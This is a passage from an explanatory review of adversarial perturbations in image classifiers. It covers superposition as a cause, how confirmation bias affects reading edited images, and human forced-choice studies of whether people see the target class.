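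Suppose an attacker wants to turn "dog" into "cat". The difference between the two directions is (−1, 1). Its dot product with each class direction shows how strongly evidence for that class affects the attack. The dot products are −1 for dog, 1 for cat and 1.4 for truck, and the most efficient perturbation changes the evidence in these proportions.

| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
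| Score before | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Change in evidence | −0.26 | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| Evidence after | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Score after | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The image still contains far more evidence for a dog than for anything else, but "cat" now has the highest score. The largest change was to the evidence for a truck. If the dog, cat and truck directions were at right angles in three dimensions, truck evidence would not affect the choice between dog and cat. The attacker would have to add enough cat evidence to outweigh the dog evidence, and the image would then really show a cat.

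In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a task of this kind, where the correct class is always the one with the most evidence. They derived the best perturbation from the directions, as above, and compared it with the one that projected gradient descent found. The two had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks at each of several budgets failed.

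The same paper proposes an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When evidence for different classes occurred independently in the training data, networks trained from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence followed a pattern that linked all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

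Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed towards each class other than the original and the target, and correlated this with the overlap between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, as many as there are classes. The two-dimensional layer reduced accuracy to 58.7%, from 89.3% with ten dimensions, so the clearest evidence comes from a rather poor classifier. Part of the correlation also follows from the chain rule, because the gradient for each class passes through that class's direction. Stronger evidence is that heavier regularisation, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As the penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used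 from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and these worked better on robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect, because a robust network's activations might be easier to rebuild for other reasons.

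Both papers present superposition as a cause of adversarial perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it can produce them by itself, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis think it might be the main cause, but acknowledge that they can't tell from their evidence how much it contributes.

Adversarial perturbations can occur without superposition. A small perturbation fools the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features, yet that classifier doesn't meet the definition of superposition, because it adds the features into a single number from which they can't be recovered individually. Nakkiran's black and white squares suggest that memorised labels are another cause. Finding an adversarial perturbation for a real classifier therefore doesn't show that superposition produced it, or that useful features did.

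### Reading a perturbation as a list of features

Amplifying a perturbation or decoding it with a better tool may not reveal which features the classifier normally uses to recognize the target class. In the example with three classes, a perfect decoder would show more truck, more cat and less dog, and a reader might conclude that the classifier associates cats with wheels. The truck evidence does raise the score for "cat" relative to "dog", so the classifier is sensitive to it. But photographs of dogs seldom contain trucks, and the overlap has little effect on how the classifier normally separates the two animals.

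Stevinson and colleagues show a similar case in an image classifier, where a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". In the last stage of the ImageNet network, Gorton and Lewis's sparse autoencoder detected an average of 126 features per clean image and 351 per image after a multi-step attack. A full list of features for one perturbation could therefore contain hundreds of entries, many of them due to how the network stores its features rather than to anything in the target class.

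This is compatible with the retraining test. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine pieces of many useful features that interfere with one another. In the example, a new classifier could learn about cats from the added cat evidence, even though the truck evidence contributes about half of the attack's effect on the first classifier. Good accuracy after retraining shows that part of the perturbation predicts the label, but the rest may be interference.

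The superposition account changes what "non-robust" refers to. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of a feature in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. A perturbation would then partly reflect one network's internal arrangement, which another network trained on the same photographs may not share.

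Ilyas and colleagues write that as long as classifiers rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. This seems right for explanations that consist of a recognisable picture, but it is less clear for descriptions in words or numbers. For example, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from only their high-frequency part, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. People can understand and test the claim that a network relies on fine detail, even if the detail looks like static to them.

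### From a whole dataset to one image

The retraining test gives good evidence that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label, that small perturbations can reverse these patterns, and that a new network can learn them. The classifier that supplied the perturbations also responds to these patterns, and since they occur in natural images, they probably influence some of its ordinary decisions. The black pixel at the edge of the frame could not influence those decisions, because its value never varied.

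But the result concerns tens of thousands of perturbations together. Although Nakkiran's two attacks each changed the original network's decision more than 99% of the time, new networks learned a fair amount from one attack's perturbations and almost nothing from the other's. A changed decision on a single image therefore can't show which kind of perturbation caused it.

The accuracy after retraining also measures the new network, which may have learned whichever part of the perturbations was easiest for it. Eric Wallace showed that networks can even learn from unperturbed images with another model's mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass as a frog. A network trained on such mistakes can learn that green suggests "frog" and classify some real frogs correctly. Its accuracy would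 show that the labels passed on something useful, but that figure alone would not show that it was the colour green, or whether the first model had relied on green when it labelled any particular frog.

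## Confirmation bias in reading edited images

A changed label on one image can be explained in several ways, so the person reading the edit has to choose among explanations, and usually expects a particular one. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and to examine contrary evidence more critically. A researcher who has spent months making a classifier robust expects its edits to show sensible features, and has many chances to find them.

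### Where expectations enter

Confirmation bias can first enter when a researcher chooses the images and target classes. Suppose that 5% of edits resemble a recognisable feature by accident. A researcher who edits ten photographs towards each of four classes produces 40 edits, and the probability that at least one has such a resemblance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the researcher publishes only the best edit, readers can't tell that it was the best of 40.

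This kind of selection can be unintentional. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare inspecting pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people report what they see in inkblots. They also repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of how a single picture can mislead. A neuron that responds to random noise may respond most strongly to a plain grey square, so a researcher who computes the image that activates it most will get something quite unlike the noise it usually responds to.

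The reader must next name the change, and knowing the target class can influence the choice. A reader who knows that the target is "dog" will easily see a snout in a dark oval, but might see an eye patch in the same oval if the target were "panda". Even a carefully chosen name can be one of several that fit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a network that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which all doctors are male and all males are doctors. A neuron that makes the network choose the masculine form could then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and finding out which requires testing it on sentences unlike the training data. A researcher looking for bias about professions will probably choose "doctor". The same ambiguity can arise in photographs, where snouts appear together with dark noses and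 a particular outline.

The researcher also decides when to stop. Three budgets, two objectives and five random starting points give 30 versions of a single edit, and the researcher may be tempted to stop at the first one that makes sense. Choices like these, which Leavitt and Morcos call "researcher degrees of freedom" (a term from psychology), can lead to a false conclusion even if each seems reasonable.

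People may accept a sensible edit as an explanation but treat an odd one as a sign that the method needs more work. For example, Santurkar and colleagues counted as a failure the edit that seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky.

### Four combinations of classifier and edit

The four cases that Dembinsky and colleagues describe for heatmaps also arise with edited images. Suppose researchers make edits for 100 classifiers. Of these, 70 are sound, meaning they rely on features people would consider relevant, and 30 are flawed. The method gives an accurate edit for 80% of each group. An inaccurate edit makes a sound classifier look flawed or a flawed one look sound.

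| | Accurate edit | Inaccurate edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 56 sensible pictures | 14 odd pictures |
| Flawed classifier | 24 odd pictures, which reveal the flaw | 6 sensible pictures, which hide the flaw |

Of the 62 sensible pictures, 56 come from sound classifiers, so a sensible picture raises the probability that a classifier is sound from 70% to 90%. Of the 38 odd pictures, 24 (63%) come from flawed classifiers, so blaming the method for an odd picture would be wrong more often than not. A picture's appearance is therefore some evidence about the classifier here.

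Suppose the researchers blame the method whenever a picture doesn't look sensible, and adjust it until the picture does. All 100 classifiers end up with sensible pictures, and 70 of them are sound. The pictures no longer provide any information, because the probability that a classifier is sound is still 70%, as it was before anyone looked. The 24 accurate reports of a flaw are also lost.

The real proportions are unknown and will differ between methods. For example, a method that relies heavily on an image generator will probably produce sensible pictures more often when the classifier is flawed. Automatic scores don't necessarily help. Dembinsky and colleagues note that many counterfactual methods already optimise their results for plausibility, so a good plausibility score is partly circular.

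The table also relies on the assumption that an accurate edit of a sound classifier looks sensible. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a two-pixel argument to explain why it may not. Suppose the second pixel shows the background, with brightness s, and the first shows the animal, which looks darker when the light behind it is stronger. The first pixel's value is y − s, where y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A classifier that adds the pixels gets (y − s) + s = y and is always right. The background is equally bright for cats and dogs on average, so on its own it gives no information about the label. But the classifier's gradient is (1, 1), so an L2 attack will change the background as much as the animal.

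A viewer would probably conclude that the classifier has wrongly learned to rely on the background, when it actually uses the background to correct for the lighting. Haufe and colleagues call such a variable a suppressor. They include counterfactual explanations among the methods that highlight suppressors, and conclude that experts can't approve or reject a model just by comparing its explanation with what they expected. Their proofs concern small constructed examples, so they don't show how often this happens with photographs. But they do show that someone who sees an odd edit should consider whether it reveals a suppressor, as well as whether the method or the classifier is bad.

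### Claims about game-playing networks

The experiments that follow are only indirect evidence about how people read adversarial edits, because they used saliency maps, highlighted text and concept images instead.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for claims about reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, often by playing a game. They found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 equated the salient areas with what the network was focusing on. Forty (87%) also included a hypothesis about what the network had learned, inferred from the map and the network's play. Only three came with other experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps.

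Some of the claims were unfalsifiable. One was that the network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove this. They conclude that researchers' expectations strongly influence which concepts they see in a saliency map.

They then tested three claims they had made from watching saliency maps of a network trained to play Atari games. They used a version of the games in which the experimenter can move objects and change the score directly.

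In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and good players open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel was highly salient, which seemed to support the popular claim that the network aims at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the salience weakened for shifts to the left and strengthened for shifts to the right, instead of simply moving with the tunnel. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't restore the original pattern either.

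In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the network used the score to guide where it went next. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. The network earned less reward in every case, by varying amounts, while the salience of the score stayed almost the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience were between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

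The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the network has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and salience was weak for all five enemies, and its direction was not consistent among them. When the experimenters moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on salience, which suggests that the observers had mostly imagined the pattern that prompted the claim.

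These results are stronger evidence about the maps than about the networks. The Breakout experiment measured salience, not where the network sent the ball, so the network may still aim the ball at tunnels in some positions. Changing the score did affect play, so the network was sensitive to the display, though the map could not show how. Atrey and colleagues also tested only one kind of network on two games. But their experiments show that a claim that seems obvious from a picture can fail when someone changes the feature the claim is about.

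### Explanation confirmation bias

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) introduced the term "explanation confirmation bias" for the habit of judging an explanation by whether it matches what one expected it to contain. In their text-based experiment, they gave 136 people eight questions each, with a short passage, an answer and, except in two control groups, an explanation of the answer. Four of the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many to expect. Some explanations highlighted words in the passage, and others were written sentences. People had produced some of the explanations and computers the rest, but the researchers told participants that they all came from an AI.

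Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones. They rated highlighting by people as more helpful than highlighting by either of two automatic methods. Participants shown highlighting from integrated gradients, the lowest-rated method, judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for those shown human highlighting and 79% for the corresponding group shown no highlighting. These differences were not statistically significant. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse (correlation −0.38), partly because half the answers were wrong, which gave distrustful participants an advantage.

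The evidence for the bias is indirect. Participants rated human highlighting higher in quality than integrated gradients only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people agreed about which words should matter and gave high ratings to maps that marked them. They admit that, while preparing the study, they too thought a map was good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and felt disappointed if it didn't. But they did not record what participants expected before seeing the maps. In a direct test, participants would mark the important words first, and researchers would then check whether the participants' ratings rise with the overlap between the map and their own marks, even when the map is known to be wrong.

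### Whether people notice an irrelevant feature

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people object when an explanation shows that an AI is using something irrelevant. The 59 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, along with an AI's decision about whether the situation was dangerous. The explanation consisted of five concept images, other images that supposedly activate the AI in a similar way. If all five share a feature with the original photograph, this suggests that the AI uses it, but if the feature varies among them, the AI probably ignores it.

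The AI was simulated, so the experimenters could decide what the images had in common. In 128 trials, they varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background or kept them the same. The first three affect how dangerous the situation is, but the backgrounds differed only superficially. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Mean rating when the same in all images | Mean rating when varied |
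|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A participant who understood the explanations should have preferred varied backgrounds, because a repeated background suggests that the AI might fail elsewhere. Participants instead rated repeated backgrounds slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. Forty participants' ratings differed by less than five points, fourteen participants preferred the same background, and five preferred variation. An instruction video had already warned them that overly similar images cast doubt on the AI's ability to recognise new situations. In particular, participants gave repeated backgrounds higher ratings when distance varied, so they favoured an irrelevant feature when the AI seemed to be missing the most important one.

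Müller and Klausing think that participants may have answered an easier question (do these images show what matters for danger?) instead of the harder one (what is the AI using?). This is related to confirmation bias, since people judge the explanation by their own idea of the task, but participants may also simply have overlooked the background. They were not railway or AI experts, and the study did not test a real classifier. Still, the repeated backgrounds were easy to see, and an edit that slightly changes the sky while adding a striking mane would probably be harder to read correctly. Later experiments with hidden cues test more directly whether explanations help people find those cues.

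### Turning a story into a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos recommend that researchers state hypotheses that could be false, compare the results with a baseline, and be most suspicious of the pictures that impress them most. Their case studies are saliency maps and single neurons, but the advice also applies to edited images.

Take the claim that "the edit adds a snout, so the classifier uses snouts". Atrey and colleagues suggest a template that links what is salient to what the network has learned and then to how it should behave. In this case, the edit adds a snout, the classifier has learned to respond to snouts, and its margin for "dog" should therefore fall when a snout disappears from a photograph. Leavitt and Morcos strengthen a vague hypothesis about neurons in several stages, and the same can be done here:

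1. "Snouts are fundamental to how the classifier sees dogs." Nobody could say what result would count against this.
2. "If snouts matter, some edits towards 'dog' will contain one." This could fail, but a researcher with enough edits will nearly always find one that looks right.
3. "Covering the snout in photographs of dogs will lower the margin for 'dog'." This predicts the result of an experiment, but covering any part of a dog might have the same effect.
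4. "In at least 120 of 200 randomly chosen photographs of dogs, covering the snout will lower the margin more than covering an equally large patch elsewhere on the head. If the classifier relies mainly on fur, covering an equal area of fur will lower it more than covering the snout."

The fourth version has a baseline and a rival explanation. If the snout and the other patch were equally important, each would have the larger effect in about 100 photographs, and the snout would have it in 120 or more only about 0.3% of the time. This assumes that the photographs are independent, so 20 pictures of one dog should not count as 20. Covering a snout also creates an unnatural image, which any real test of the prediction has to account for.

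A researcher whose prediction fails can still keep the explanation by adding an exception, such as that the classifier uses snouts only when the dog faces the camera. The exception might be true, but it is a new prediction and needs new photographs to test it. If the researcher explains every failure with another exception based on the same photographs, the claim can't be refuted.

### Safeguards

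Writing down the prediction before looking at the test images limits how much researchers can change it to fit what they see. The record should include the feature, the classifier, the attack's objective and budget, the number of images and the result that would count as failure. Researchers who have already looked at edits can still do this if they set aside a second group of photographs until the prediction is written down.

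A random number generator can then choose the photographs and target classes. The sample should include photographs the classifier gets wrong, since Pafla and colleagues found that people rated explanations very differently depending on whether the answer was correct. If there is only room to print eight edits, they can be the first eight in the random order. If a striking example is also worth showing, Leavitt and Morcos suggest reporting where it lies in the whole distribution.

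The people who describe the edits should not know the target class or which classifier produced the edits. A reader who doesn't know the target is "dog" has less reason to call a dark oval a snout. Hiding the class works poorly for very realistic edits, because anyone can see what they depict, but readers can still be kept from knowing which classifier produced them. Blinding also can't establish faithfulness, because blind readers may all see a snout that has no effect on the classifier's decision.

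Mixing in edits from a control classifier shows how often readers would name the feature anyway. The control could be an untrained network, as in the test by Väth and colleagues, or one trained on shuffled labels. If readers report a snout in 60 of 100 edits from the explained classifier and 45 of 100 from the control, most of the reports can be explained without reference to what the explained classifier learned. But the control edits have to be about as visible as the others. If they are all faint static, readers will soon learn to recognise them and the comparison won't be blind.

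Researchers should report every failure, including edits that did not change the label, edits whose changes nobody could name, and settings they tried and abandoned. Suppose they attempt 200 edits and 150 change the label. Readers can name a change in 60 of those 150, and in 45 of the 60 it is a snout. "Three quarters of the recognisable edits added a snout" and "23% of the attempts added a snout" are both accurate, but the second gives a much better idea of how often the explanation applies.

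### The case for looking freely

These rules could make it harder to discover anything unexpected. Few researchers would have written down in advance that a horse classifier might depend on blue sky, so somebody had to notice it by looking at the edits. A rule that allowed only planned comparisons would also have kept Atrey and colleagues from finding that the score in Amidar was salient, which surprised them and led to an informative experiment.

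None of these critics wants to forbid such inspection. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as a tool for exploration, and Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step. They add that a visualisation doesn't have to test a hypothesis if it suggests one that another method can test. I think this applies to edited images too, so an edit can be worth making even if it turns out to be a poor explanation.

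But free inspection also determines which hypotheses get tested. Somebody who notices only snouts and ears will write careful predictions about snouts and ears and never test the sky. The participants in the railway experiment mostly overlooked the background, even after a warning. It therefore makes sense to spend some of the exploration on the odd edits and ask what each would imply about the classifier if it were accurate. For the horse classifier, horses photographed against a grey sky should get lower scores, which a researcher could begin to check by sorting existing photographs.

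## Testing whether people see the target class

Researchers who describe their own edits already know which class to look for. In a forced-choice test, participants who haven't been told the target class see an image and pick one answer from a fixed set. They agree with the classifier if they pick the class it gave. Of the four claims about an edited image, this tests recognition, the claim that people see the change as belonging to the class.

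### The forced-choice design

Someone who guesses among n answers will agree with the classifier on 1/n of the images, which is 50% for two answers and 25% for four. Only agreement above this chance level counts as evidence.

Photographs are harder to test with, because a photograph of a dog with a faint perturbation towards "cat" still shows a dog, and anyone with enough time will say so. Researchers can show the image for a fraction of a second, often followed by a mask (a busy pattern that cuts short the viewer's processing of the image), so that people make mistakes, and then count how often they answer "cat". Or they can show two versions of the same photograph for as long as the participant likes and ask which is more like a cat. Both versions show the same dog, so recognising the dog doesn't help participants choose.

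The design also needs a control perturbation, because almost any change can cause mistakes by covering the dog's face. One good control is the same perturbation turned upside down. It has the same size and pixel values, but it no longer lines up with the photograph and loses most of its effect on networks. If people say "cat" more often with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, the size of the change can't be the reason.

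The choice of alternative labels matters as much as the control. Suppose a classifier labels a round yellow blob "bagel", and the experiment draws its labels from a list of 48. A viewer notices only that the blob is round and yellow. Ten of the 48 labels fit that description, so the viewer guesses among whichever of those ten are offered.

| Labels on offer | Agreement with the classifier | Chance |
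|---|---|---|
| "Bagel" and one random label | 90% | 50% |
| "Bagel" and three random labels | 74% | 25% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| "Bagel" and three other labels that fit | 25% | 25% |

The viewer knows equally little in every row. In the first row, the random label fits the blob in only 9 of 47 cases, so the viewer usually picks "bagel" by elimination. Agreement of 90% therefore doesn't show that the viewer saw a bagel, since they may have seen only a yellow disc.

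### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments on five sets of images that other researchers had made to fool networks. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, and in all but one experiment asked them to guess what it had answered. They recruited 1,800 people online and excluded those who answered too fast to have looked, which left between 161 and 195 people in each of the first seven experiments and 368 in the last.

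Half of the experiments used 48 "fooling images", which are patterns that an evolutionary algorithm built up until a network confidently gave them a label, rather than edited photographs. When participants chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, they agreed with the network 74% of the time. Colour alone might explain this, so in the second experiment Zhou and Firestone offered the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". In the third they offered all 48 labels at once, and in a variant they left the machine out of the instructions and asked "What is this?".

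The other experiments used images that look like television static, handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with an odd surface texture. For the digits, participants had to choose among the nine digits other than the original one. In every experiment, most participants agreed with the network more often than they would have by guessing.

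The two researchers thought participants would probably not have identified the target classes without a list of labels. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known panda photograph that a network classifies as a gibbon after a faint perturbation is added. They compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. The cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but neither a network nor a participant in a forced-choice test can indicate the difference.

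### How much agreement there was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the earlier study mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, so a participant with two matches and 46 misses counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one match. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average percentage of images on which participants and the network agreed.

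| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static-like images | Which image fits the label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
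| 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with an altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns are correct. The first shows that the ability to pick up something from these images is widespread, and the second shows that this ability is limited. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images.

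The 10% agreement with 48 labels matches the viewer who narrows every image to ten labels, but that viewer would have reached 90% with two labels, and real participants reached 74%. Participants evidently read some images much better than others. Dujmović and colleagues looked at the images one by one and found a few that depict the class, such as a "chainlink fence" that looks like one. Others had a feature that fits the label but also fits many other labels. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. The most popular human answer differed from the network's label for three quarters of the images, but the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, as Zhou and Firestone had pointed out.

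### Harder alternatives and other images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, each with 200 participants. The first used ten of the fooling images, with four labels offered for each. One group chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The other group chose between the network's label and three that the researchers had picked because they shared a visible feature with the image. For example, an image with a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano" from 1,000 possible labels with more than 99% confidence, came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement in this group was 28.5%, just above the chance level of 25%.

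This result shows the effect from the bagel example in real participants. These images looked hardly more like a volcano than like a lighter, and a reader who says that an edit "shows a volcano" is claiming more than that. The images may still contain something of the target class, because choosing rival labels that resemble an image can lower agreement, even below chance if the rivals fit better.

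The second experiment used different images but kept the random labels. The algorithm had produced five fooling images for each class, and a separate group of 100 people picked the most and least typical. People agreed with the network at a rate well above chance on the most typical images and below chance on the least typical, although the network was equally confident about both. A researcher could therefore support either conclusion by choosing which of the five images to print.

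The third experiment used ten labels, so chance was 10%. Agreement was 26% for images that fool networks trained on photographs and near chance for those that fool networks trained on handwritten digits. For the fourth experiment, the team made its own images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a standard network was more than 99% confident. Participants saw three of these images and had to say which one contained the target class. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image.

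The last experiment used 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. People again did better than chance with random labels, but slightly worse than chance with rival labels. Pairs of networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because one of the researchers first removed any image that looked like a real example of its class. Still, scores based on agreement between classifiers can mislead, because ten networks can recognise a "volcano" that people do not.

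### Small changes to photographs

Most visual counterfactuals begin with a photograph, so fooling images are an imperfect guide to them. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested perturbed photographs on people. According to Zhou and Firestone, participants saw the images for 63 milliseconds, and the team computed the perturbations through a model of the human retina to suit them to human eyes. Dujmović and colleagues report that people became slightly more likely to call a cat a dog when the perturbation targeted "dog", and that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

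Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included Elsayed, ran a larger study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with perturbations computed from several networks together. They first showed 38 people photographs briefly, with each pixel value changed by up to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, and asked them to choose between the true class and the target. Participants chose the target more often than with the upside-down control, by between 4 and 9 percentage points (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread, was 0.66). Part of this difference may have arisen because some perturbations hid important parts of the object. In a version with no time limit, people still made more errors with the real perturbation than with the control (13.5% against 8.9%).

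Three further experiments, each with about 390 people, used changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 and let participants look for as long as they liked. In each, participants saw two versions of one photograph and said which was more like a given class:

- A photograph of a cat, perturbed towards "cat" in one version and away from it in the other. People may simply have preferred the sharper of the two.
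- A photograph of something else, such as an omelette, perturbed towards "cat" in one version and with the mirror image of that perturbation in the other. The two perturbations match in size but may not be equally visible.
- The omelette again, perturbed towards "cat" in one version and towards another class, such as "truck", in the other. Some blocks of trials asked for the more cat-like version and others for the more truck-like one.

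The last design is the most convincing, because a participant who always picks the more distorted picture will get one question right and the other wrong, averaging 50%. Its drawback is that few people have a clear idea of what would make an omelette look like a cat.

In all three experiments, people favoured the same version as the networks. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they chose it between 53% and 55% of the time in the first experiment and between 55% and 57% in the other two. The preference grew with the size of the perturbation but was already reliable at a change of 2, which hardly anyone would notice. At that size in the third experiment, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations gave it 85.3% of the time.

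People would give the predicted answer 52% of the time if they saw the cat in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest, since half of the guesses would match the prediction (0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52). The same rate could also come from a very slight pull toward the cat in every trial. Either way, it took hundreds of participants to detect the effect, and a person who inspects one such edit will almost certainly see only the omelette. Even with changes of 16, people made few mistakes when the team simply asked what a photograph showed.

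### Standard and robust classifiers compared

The effect becomes very large when the perturbations come from a robust classifier. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed the same photographs with four versions of one network, a standard one and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants saw each perturbed photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes, so chance was 11%. The researchers mixed in pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

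They studied L2 budgets up to 30, a size at which random noise doesn't stop people from recognising objects. Two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. At a budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 made people abandon the original class about 90% of the time. With targeted perturbations, people chose the target class 60% of the time. Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people's answers and never steered them towards the target. A control that blended the photograph with a real image of the target class, up to the same budget, didn't steer them towards it either.

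Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the result does not depend on rushing people. But the perturbation had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as it changed those of a second, similarly trained network.

The size of the perturbation probably doesn't explain why these results are so much stronger than the ones with omelettes. An L2 length of 30 over 150,528 values is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, not much more than the maximum change of 16 in the untimed experiments. An L2 attack can concentrate its changes on the object, which may help people see them. But Gaziv and colleagues used the same photographs and the same kind of limit on perturbation size for standard and robust networks, and the results still differed enormously.

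These human data support what Tsipras and colleagues inferred by looking at their own pictures. The results also depend heavily on the question people are asked. A choice among nine animals would probably not reveal a preference of two percentage points, so the null result for the standard network does not conflict with the small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

Properties other than adversarial training also matter. In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared two networks with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%). One was convolutional, which means it applies small local filters across the image. The other used self-attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence each other directly. People clearly preferred the self-attention network's perturbations as pictures of the target (d = 0.91). Those perturbations contained more edges, and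 people's choices correlated weakly with the difference in edges. Classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore produce perturbations that differ in how well people see the target class in them.

### Teaching people with perturbations

If people can interpret these perturbations, the perturbations might also help them learn. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust network to perturb images further towards their true class. They first tested this with 62 people who saw photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original images to 84% on images perturbed with an L2 budget of 20. Ordinary tools that adjust contrast and lighting had no significant effect, even though they changed the images more.

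The learning experiments used classes that participants didn't know: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue. Each class had a meaningless Greek name. Participants practised on 128 images, learning the right answer after each one, then classified 40 new, unaltered images without feedback. In the full method, practice began with strongly enhanced images that the network had selected as easy. The enhancement budget started at 8 and halved after every block of 16 images, and the last two blocks were unenhanced. The team also trained some groups with only the enhancement and others with only the selection by difficulty, to test each separately.

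| Practice images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the budget shrinking | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and selected | 60% | 47% |

Chance is 25% in both tasks, and Talbot and colleagues report each gain as a percentage increase in the margin above chance. For the moths, that margin grew from 22 points to 35, which they report as a gain of 57.6%, calculated before rounding. The gain was 72.3% for skin lesions and 33.1% for colon tissue. The full method did not do significantly better than enhancement alone.

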